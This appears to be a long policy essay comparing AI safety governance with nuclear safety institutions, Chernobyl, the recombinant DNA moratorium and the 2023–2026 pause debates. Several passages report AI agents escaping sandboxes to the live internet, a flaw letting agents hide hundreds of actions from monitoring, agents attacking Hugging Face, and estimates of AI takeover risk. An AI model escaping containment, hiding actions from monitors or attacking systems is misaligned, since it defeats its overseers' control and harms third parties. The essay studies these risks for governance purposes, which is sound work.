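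In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that seemed bound to have disasters but rarely did, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found crews that trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. When flying became intense on the carriers, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. This partly answers Perrow's point about management. The work became high reliability theory, which holds that an organisation can run a hazardous technology for a long time with very few serious accidents if it puts safety first and keeps learning.

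The political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found so many close calls that he sided with Perrow. American power reactors have not had another meltdown since 1979, which somewhat favours the Berkeley group. But a long period without one doesn't refute Perrow's theory, which doesn't specify how often accidents should happen.

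Both theories have fairly clear implications for a company that runs thousands of AI agents at once. The agents may share files, passwords and messages, so they can affect one another in ways nobody has anticipated, and they act within seconds. Perrow's theory predicts that even careful companies will keep having incidents, and that adding agents to monitor the others will create new ways to fail. Its remedy is to change the structure by reducing connections between agents, delaying irreversible actions, and running smaller fleets or none. High reliability theory instead predicts that incident rates will differ widely between companies with similar fleets, and will fall over time at those that study their near misses.

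Comparing incident rates across companies could test this, if somebody collected the figures in a common form. But the Berkeley theory has a weakness here. A carrier crew uses much the same equipment for decades, while an AI developer may replace its models within months, so some of what its staff have learned goes out of date.

### How INPO inspects its members

After Three Mile Island, reactor operators had little choice but to prioritise reliability, because the accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, and the NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the standard study of how the industry responded.

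The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company in Atlanta. INPO describes its present size in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial plant in the United States belongs to it, and their dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million. Chief executives of the member companies sit on its board. It has about 305 permanent employees, and members lend it others for 18 to 24 months at a time. INPO also expected to borrow some 650 people in 2025 for short assignments, including visits to plants, so the people who inspect a reactor include operators and engineers who run other companies' reactors.

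INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how its inspections worked at the time. A team of 15 to 20 visited each plant about every two years, watched its operators handle simulated emergencies, and compared what it saw with standards that the industry had helped to write and had set above the legal minimum. INPO then rated the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The chief executive heard the rating privately at the final meeting. INPO still gives numerical ratings, and it now monitors plants continuously between visits. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that almost 70 per cent of stations needed only the lowest level of attention.

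Members may not share the reports outside their own companies, so people living near a plant cannot read its report. Members also may not use the reports for competitive advantage, and they avoid bringing them into lawsuits. INPO believes plant staff will speak frankly only if they know that nobody will use their words against them. But Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together, does receive the reports, and the results affect what members pay. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that INPO discovers and the plant does not report.

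If a member ignores INPO, it can go to the chief executive, then to the company's board, and finally suspend the company's membership. As of 2007 it had never suspended a member. But Rees's account of Peach Bottom, the plant the NRC closed in 1987 over sleeping operators, suggests that INPO was weak on its own. INPO had complained to the owner for years without much effect. Its scathing assessment helped push out the company's top executives only after the NRC had shut the plant.

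It is hard to say how much INPO has improved safety. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 per cent of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. These are INPO's own figures, and the NRC also changed a great deal after the accident. It demanded better operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. The acid leak at Davis-Besse, which had nearly eaten through the reactor's lid by 2002, went on for years while both organisations were overseeing the plant. INPO afterwards made every American station study the case, the kind of warning the operators at Three Mile Island never got.

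### Paying for one another's accidents

Federal law also makes the operators share the cost of an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides two layers of compensation for the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators in the country pay an equal share of the excess for each large reactor they run, up to about $158 million per reactor.

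If an accident did $2 billion of damage, the plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme would split the remaining $1.5 billion, at about $15.8 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $316 million for an accident at a plant it had never run, so it has a good reason to care how other companies train their staff.

Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks this arrangement explains why the industry founded INPO so quickly, but that seems doubtful. Congress had added the shared layer only in 1975, and in 1979 it could cost an operator at most $5 million per reactor, much less than a long shutdown would. The accident also didn't draw on the shared layer. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, well within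 the $140 million of private cover. Fear of the public and the regulator is a likelier motive, though the larger sums at stake today may help to keep INPO going.

Insurance for the plant itself gives INPO more direct power. Since the accident, the NRC has required each site to carry at least $1.06 billion in insurance to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL now sells that cover. INPO warned in 2007 that a utility suspended from membership would have trouble getting insured. A company can leave INPO, but it may then be unable to meet the conditions for running a reactor.

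The law also protects the operators by capping their liability. With a small surcharge, the two layers can pay about $16.3 billion for one accident, and Congress decides how to handle damage beyond that. Damage from the Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so critics call the cap a subsidy.

### The proposals for an AI version

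David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should copy INPO. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, which he discloses, but is not an employee. Victor argues that AI companies, like reactor operators, depend on public confidence that any one of them could destroy, so they should form a consortium to inspect one another. It would begin with a few large firms working in the United States and add others later. He thinks waiting would make this harder because more companies would have to agree.

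Victor does not think the staffing would work as it does at INPO, because AI companies will not want to lend out their best engineers or let rivals see their secrets. He proposes hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. This would probably produce competent inspectors, but it would lose part of what makes INPO useful, which is that borrowed engineers take what they learn back to their own plants.

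In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor described another limit of the analogy. The nuclear precedent mostly concerns the risks of operating a technology, rather than the risks of inventing one, as when researchers create a dangerous organism in a laboratory. An AI version of INPO could therefore check how a company isolates its agents, guards its passwords and responds when staff raise an alarm. It would have much less precedent for judging whether a company should train a new kind of model at all.

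Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, makes a similar case in the October 2026 Live Science article. He wants rival developers to evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on abilities that no model should have, and let independent auditors check compliance. He accepts that this arrangement could become a cartel or a publicity exercise, and thinks it can work only if the state enforces it.

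AI companies have so far offered something looser. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside AI companies and check that the companies understand their risks. He committed Anthropic to this, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to match it at OpenAI. Evaluators who are always present could see more than a team that visits every two years, but Victor thinks they would lack the independence they need. They would also create little pressure from other companies unless somebody compared their findings and told each chief executive where his company stood.

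The White House accord of 29 September brings several rivals into one arrangement with outside auditors. It is not binding, and Common Dreams dismisses it as self-regulation that amounts to no regulation. INPO is also formally voluntary, so being voluntary does not by itself make the accord ineffective. The difference is that a reactor operator that left INPO would soon hear from its insurer, and probably from the NRC.

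### What INPO had that AI developers lack

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists three parallels the commission saw between the industries: the worst company can ruin everyone's reputation, nobody can operate without government permission, and the companies know more than any official could. In 2011 the oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. INPO does no lobbying because it thinks promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility.

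The third parallel clearly holds for AI developers, who employ most of the people who understand frontier models. The second does not, because no American authority can refuse them permission to operate, although some bills before Congress would create such an authority. Victor considers this the biggest danger to his plan. He told KPBS that nearly every successful case of self-regulation happened because a government was ready to impose something worse, and that Washington is signaling that it does not want to regulate AI.

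The parallel about reputation is also weaker than it looks. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly and state officials set their prices, so no other utility won customers because of the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI developer might well win customers from a rival whose agents had broken into a hospital's computer systems. It would suffer too only if the public or the government turned against the whole industry. Victor himself doubts that any escape so far has been serious enough to prompt real self-regulation.

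Competition also affects what companies will tell one another. A utility could explain how it maintained its pumps without revealing anything it could have sold, but an AI company that explains how an agent got out of its sandbox may reveal what an unreleased model can do. INPO's members have kept sharing information even where deregulation has made them competitors. This is some evidence for Victor's side, although they had already been sharing for many years by then.

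The start-ups now designing new reactors, many of which came out of Silicon Valley, may be a better guide to how AI companies would behave. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Three others indicated that they might join, and a fourth, Oklo, hoped to do so as early as 2026. Gallier reports that INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with developers who want to protect their designs. The shared insurance may not give them a reason to join, because reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay into the second layer. If INPO has trouble recruiting such companies after more than four decades of results, a new body for AI should expect more trouble.

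AI developers have no equivalent of the shared liability, but Congress could create one. If six companies had to split equally any damage above the first $500 million, the same $2 billion accident would cost each of them $250 million, and each would want to know what the others were doing. The reactor scheme works because licences show who is in the pool and an accident happens at a known plant. For AI, Congress would have to decide which developers belong in the pool, and who pays when a third party causes the damage with a model they downloaded and altered.

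### The case for public control

The opinion article in Common Dreams rejects private oversight in favour of a federal licence. No contract could override an order to pause under that licence, and developers would need insurance funds on the scale of the plausible harm. Executives who overrode safety findings would be personally liable. The contracts matter because Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. A company with such bills might find it very hard to pause on the advice of a panel of its competitors. In 1979 a utility could often recover the cost of safety work through the electricity prices that state officials set.

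Victor answers that the industry supplied the best experts, and that inspectors who do not know what to look for can do more harm than good. Ho Nieh, the chairman of the NRC, gave this some support when he told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But this argument is about who should inspect, and does not settle who should have the power to close a plant or stop a release. The nuclear industry separates these roles in training. INPO runs the accreditation of plants' training programmes, but a board with a majority from outside the utilities makes the decisions, and the NRC checks every year that the process still satisfies its rule. Congress could similarly have AI companies' engineers carry out inspections and reserve the power to stop a release for a public authority.

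Even then, officials may treat good private inspection as a reason to inspect less themselves. Nieh has justified a plan to cut the NRC's own plant visits by citing the industry's strong safety culture, but several companies about to enter the industry have not yet joined the body that oversees that culture.

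## Chernobyl and the argument for a pause

After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators agreed to inspect one another and kept their plants running. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think AI developers should stop work instead. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue for this partly by analogy with the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. Their argument depends on how fast a chain reaction can grow.

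### Chain reactions and delayed neutrons

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady if *k* is 1, and grows if *k* is above 1.

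Suppose *k* is 1.001. Power then grows by 0.1 per cent with each generation of neutrons, or about 2.7-fold over 1,000 generations. Most neutrons leave the nucleus immediately and cause the next fission within roughly 0.0001 seconds. If all neutrons did this, 1,000 generations would take 0.1 seconds, and power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for anyone to move a control rod in time.

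But fragments of the split nuclei release about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons late, after around 13 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to about 0.1 seconds (0.0065 × 13 is 0.08). The same 2.7-fold growth then takes roughly 100 seconds, long enough for people and motors to push in rods that absorb neutrons.

The delay helps only while the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, a point engineers call prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth on their own, and the short time applies.

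Enrico Fermi stayed far below prompt criticality when he started the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the reactor's *k* at 1.0006. With a generation time of 0.1 seconds, power should double about every 115 seconds, which is close to the actual doubling time of about two minutes. Fermi let the power grow 16,000-fold in 28 minutes and then shut the reactor down, as he had planned.

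### What happened at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactors used graphite to slow neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium, and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. If it boiled, more neutrons survived, so power rose and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction. Chernobyl's control rods had a fault too. Each had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod was lowered, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the reaction there.

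On 25 April 1986 the staff of reactor 4 began lowering its power for a safety test. They wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam supply stopped, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The grid controller in Kyiv needed electricity and made them wait at half power for about nine hours, so a night shift that had hardly prepared for the test had to run it. Meanwhile, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core.

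Soon after midnight the power fell almost to nothing. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to overcome the xenon, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat. They went ahead even though the test plan called for at least 700. At 1:23:04 they cut the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, and more water boiled. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, and their graphite sections displaced water first. Within a few seconds the reaction passed prompt criticality, the fuel burst, and steam threw the reactor's roughly 1,000-tonne lid into the air. The reactor had no Western-style containment building. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. The fire spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

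Engineers in Lithuania had noticed in 1983 that rods of this type could raise the power as they entered the reactor. The designers told other plants but did not change the rods, and the operating instructions at Chernobyl did not mention the effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers mostly blamed the operators in 1986, then shifted much of the blame to the design in a revised report in 1992.

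### From reactors to a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares name four things that make reactors hard to control. The process runs faster than people can react, and the margin between useful power and disaster is narrow. The process also amplifies itself, as it did at Chernobyl when boiling water sped up the reaction, and complications such as xenon and graphite tips confuse the people in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares think all four apply to AI, which acts at computer speed and may soon improve itself. Nobody can read an AI's inner workings, whereas the physicists at least had a theory of the chain reaction.

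Their route from there to a worldwide ban has roughly five steps:

1. Developers train a model without being able to set its goals directly, so it may end up pursuing something they did not want.
2. An AI much more capable than people would have reasons to take the resources people depend on, and it would succeed.
3. Developers can test their methods only on models too weak to do this. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the book, compares this to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft arrives. If the methods fail on the first model that is strong enough, nobody gets another try.
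4. Engineers who understood their machine far better still had Chernobyl, so AI developers should not expect to succeed first time.
5. The result is the same whichever company or country builds the AI. So everyone has to stop, under an agreement that governments enforce, for instance by keeping track of AI chips.

The researchers don't think building AI more slowly is enough. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* points out that they want even Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to put safety first, to shut down.

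The reactor comparison supports only the fourth step, not the claims that an AI would turn against people or that it would win. Even for that step, Chernobyl is mixed evidence, because its reactor had a known defect that most others lacked. Universities run TRIGA research reactors, which operators deliberately push past prompt criticality. The fuel weakens the reaction as it heats up, so the power falls again within a fraction of a second. The narrow margin that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is real, but good design can make crossing it harmless. The Soviet Union changed the rods and fuel in its other Chernobyl-type reactors, and Russia still runs several of them.

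Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that those fixes came after the explosion. That is a good answer if the third step is right, so their argument depends mostly on that step. If early AI disasters are likely to be survivable, as Chernobyl was for nearly everybody, the lesson of Chernobyl is that AI needs better designs and franker warnings between companies. Anyone who expects the first disaster to be unsurvivable already has a reason to stop, with or without the Chernobyl analogy.

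Fermi's reactor had no containment building, stood in a large city and had high-school dropouts stacking the bricks. It was safe because Fermi understood it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think inspectors with rulebooks would have added little if he had not. By the same reasoning, licensing frontier models would give false comfort until somebody understands them, which is awkward for anyone who cites Yudkowsky and Soares in favour of licensing.

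### Objections to the book

Transformer's *Book Review* praises the book's attack on the casual way developers talk about the risks, but calls the five pages on reactors and Chernobyl misplaced. That seems a little harsh, since Chernobyl is a concrete case of trained people taking only seconds to lose control of a process they had run for years.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the more basic complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse incomplete understanding with lack of control. People grew food for thousands of years without biochemistry, and complex systems often correct themselves. But farmers who misjudged a crop could usually plant again the next year, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers would not get a second chance.

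Other critics dispute the second step. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence could kill everyone but says the book does not defend the assumptions that follow. In his mostly sympathetic review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson doubts that an AI's goals are as independent of its abilities as the argument requires.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer two further objections in an imaginary dialogue in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*. The first objection is that every self-reinforcing process runs into a limit. The reply is that the limit need not be low, with a bullet as the example. The second objection is that scientists cannot agree where the dangerous threshold lies, and the reply is that this is a reason to worry more. The first reply is right. The second is less decisive, because not knowing where the threshold lies is also a reason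 to measure it, if that can be done safely.

### Measuring the feedback in AI research

Fermi's team counted neutrons as the pile grew and calculated how many more layers it needed to sustain a chain reaction. They could do this because a pile below that threshold multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99.

Similar arithmetic crudely describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Suppose each improvement speeds up research enough to produce another half as large. The improvements shrink toward nothing and add up to twice the first one. If each improvement instead produces one at least as large, progress keeps accelerating until chips, data or something else runs short.

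Tom Cunningham and eight other economists built more careful models of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call their estimates a first draft and say the most uncertain part is how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They add that several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration, but the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

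METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, draws on 11 weeks of research into the company's internal test scores, staffing data and interviews. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica also lists weaknesses in the 1.9 estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, and comes largely from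 tasks with clear right answers.

Outsiders cannot check much of this measurement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show rivals how to go faster. That may well be true, but the public still has to take the measurement on trust.

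Even if the 1.9 figure is exactly right, it does not show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more, or the doubling could be the start of a runaway acceleration. To tell which, one would have to know whether each new model brings a larger gain than the last. In staff surveys, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, far more than the increase in the rate of progress. Either they overestimate how much AI helps, or something else, perhaps computing power for experiments, is slowing the work. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

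Cunningham and colleagues' judgement still holds after the autumn, but by a smaller margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Before going public, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. He opposes giving AI control over building its successors, but fears that alarm about any feedback at all will lead to rules against ordinary uses of AI in research.

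Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect such measurements to settle the matter in time. Later in the book, as Ethics Unwrapped notes, they return to Chernobyl as an example of how people disbelieve a disaster while it is happening. Senior staff at the plant insisted for hours that the reactor was intact.

### Calls for a pause, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not. It also reports that researchers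 including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter overlooked the harm AI was already doing. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk launched his own AI company that same year.

The idea of a pause came back in 2026, this time from inside the industry. In June, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. An open letter in July was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement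 that included China.

He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or scheme in any serious way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he said, would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but governments could have used those six months to work out how to verify a halt, which they still cannot do.

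Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay within hours, but the two governments that matter most did not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, and that China's state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026) disputes this last claim in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so no purely American plan can do it. He would pause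 AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, took a position between them in a series of lectures in November. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and institutions to slow down much more sharply later.

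### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted some of their work in 2026. The table gives the main cases.

| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | The attack on Hugging Face | After about two weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 1 October, after repairs and tests |
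| Anthropic, November | Large-scale initial training of its next model | None, according to Amodei | January, or later if safety work is behind |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | When detection improves |

The September case is the best documented. A model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting that the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired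 every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the reviewers had not verified this claim.

Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks or more, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is more than most pauses achieve. In each of these cases, though, the company itself decided when to stop and whether it had done enough to start again. Airlines could not make that decision about the Boeing 737 MAX, which stayed grounded until aviation authorities accepted the repairs. Rivals also carried on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile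 account of Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini models from Google between mid-October and late November.

Amodei's other measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model to make future models more capable, though safety work may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

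A wait between models is closer to the delayed neutrons than to a control rod. A control rod lowers *k*, whereas a wait lengthens the time between generations without changing the strength of the feedback. According to METR's account, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If all progress stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen that cycle by a third and 90 days would triple it. In practice the older models would keep working, so the effect would be smaller. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that a runaway might need six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He finds the offer almost too feeble for words.

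His contempt is understandable, but delayed neutrons do not stop a reactor either. They give people time to use the control rods. A different proposal could serve as the rods in Amodei's plan: government or licensed testers would have the power to block a company's releases and its internal training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, lists this as one of five principles for legislation. Without such a power, a longer wait only postpones the effects of the feedback.

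### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have paused a whole line of research once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, which let them give bacteria genes that no bacterium had ever carried. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee, made up of Berg and ten other scientists, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause this kind of work.

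The letter covered two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also urged caution with animal DNA in general, but did not ask for limits on the rest of molecular biology. It asked for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew roughly how long the pause would last.

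No government enforced the moratorium, yet Berg later wrote that laboratories observed it, and no serious breach came to light. Compliance was easier because few groups had the skill, and most of them knew one another. The people asking for restraint led the field and were giving up their own experiments. Public agencies paid for most of the work and could have cut off funding to anyone who ignored the request. There was also little money to lose, since Genentech, the first company to build its business on the method, was not founded until 1976.

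About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with rules. They matched precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms with filtered air, and kept the ban on the most dangerous experiments. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

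A pause on frontier AI would have one of these advantages, since only a few companies can train the largest models, but it would lack most of the others. The companies depend on private money, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in the same month it announced its delay. Berg thought in 2008 that scientists have to act before corporate researchers dominate a field, because afterwards it is too late. AI developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria that made it possible to approve experiments at Asilomar. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter had an end date but no agreed idea of what would make it safe to go on, and Anthropic's only condition for January is that Anthropic itself be satisfied.

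### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) against the common view that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Her examples of restraint include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, genetically altering human embryos, and geoengineering (large-scale attempts to cool the planet). She finds embryos especially telling because many countries could gain from altering them and no worldwide treaty forbids it, yet hardly anyone tries. When a Chinese scientist did, China imprisoned him.

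Her cases refute the claim that restraint never works, and people who call a pause impossible should explain why AI differs from cloning. The most likely answer is that a cloned child gives a country no advantage for decades, if ever, while a better model can earn money or break into computers within weeks. Many people also find cloning repellent, so restraint needs much less enforcement. Some of her cases are also warnings about restraint. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, and she puts deaths from the bacterium at about 500,000 a year worldwide.

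Biological weapons, also on her list, are a closer match for AI because rival armies wanted them. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banned them in the 1970s. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

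## Slow and costly reactors as a warning against regulation

Katja Grace's list of technologies that people held back includes nuclear power, and many people think holding it back was a terrible mistake. In their view, safety rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and the smoke killed far more people than reactor accidents have. They expect strict AI rules to do similar damage by preventing many medicines and discoveries along with a few accidents.

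In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, blames the shortage of nuclear power on the precautionary principle. Under that principle, developers should prove a new technology safe before anyone uses it. He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

The nuclear half of this argument holds only if regulation caused much of the cost of reactors and whatever replaced nuclear power was deadlier. The evidence for the second claim is much better than for the first.

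### Why reactors became expensive

For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. American reactors begun around 1967 cost $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those finished after the Three Mile Island accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000. Costs rose much more slowly in France, and in South Korea they fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. From these differences, they concluded that nothing inherent in the technology makes reactors increasingly expensive. The study came from the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power.

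Lovering and her colleagues did not estimate how much of the American rise came from regulation. South Korea licenses its reactors too, so the mere existence of licensing cannot explain the rise. The country also had one state-owned utility that repeatedly built similar designs with experienced crews. Some of South Korea's saving may have come from weak enforcement. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged test certificates for thousands of parts.

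Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler, who had earlier written about rising costs in the United States and France, published a critical reply in 2017. They distrusted the Korean figures, which no independent auditor had checked, and objected that overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up during construction. If a builder spends $5 billion evenly over five years and borrows at 8 per cent, the debt on completion is about $6.1 billion. If the builder spends the same $5 billion over 12 years, the debt is about $8.2 billion. Regulators can slow construction, so part of the interest may be a cost of regulation, but neither side measured how much.

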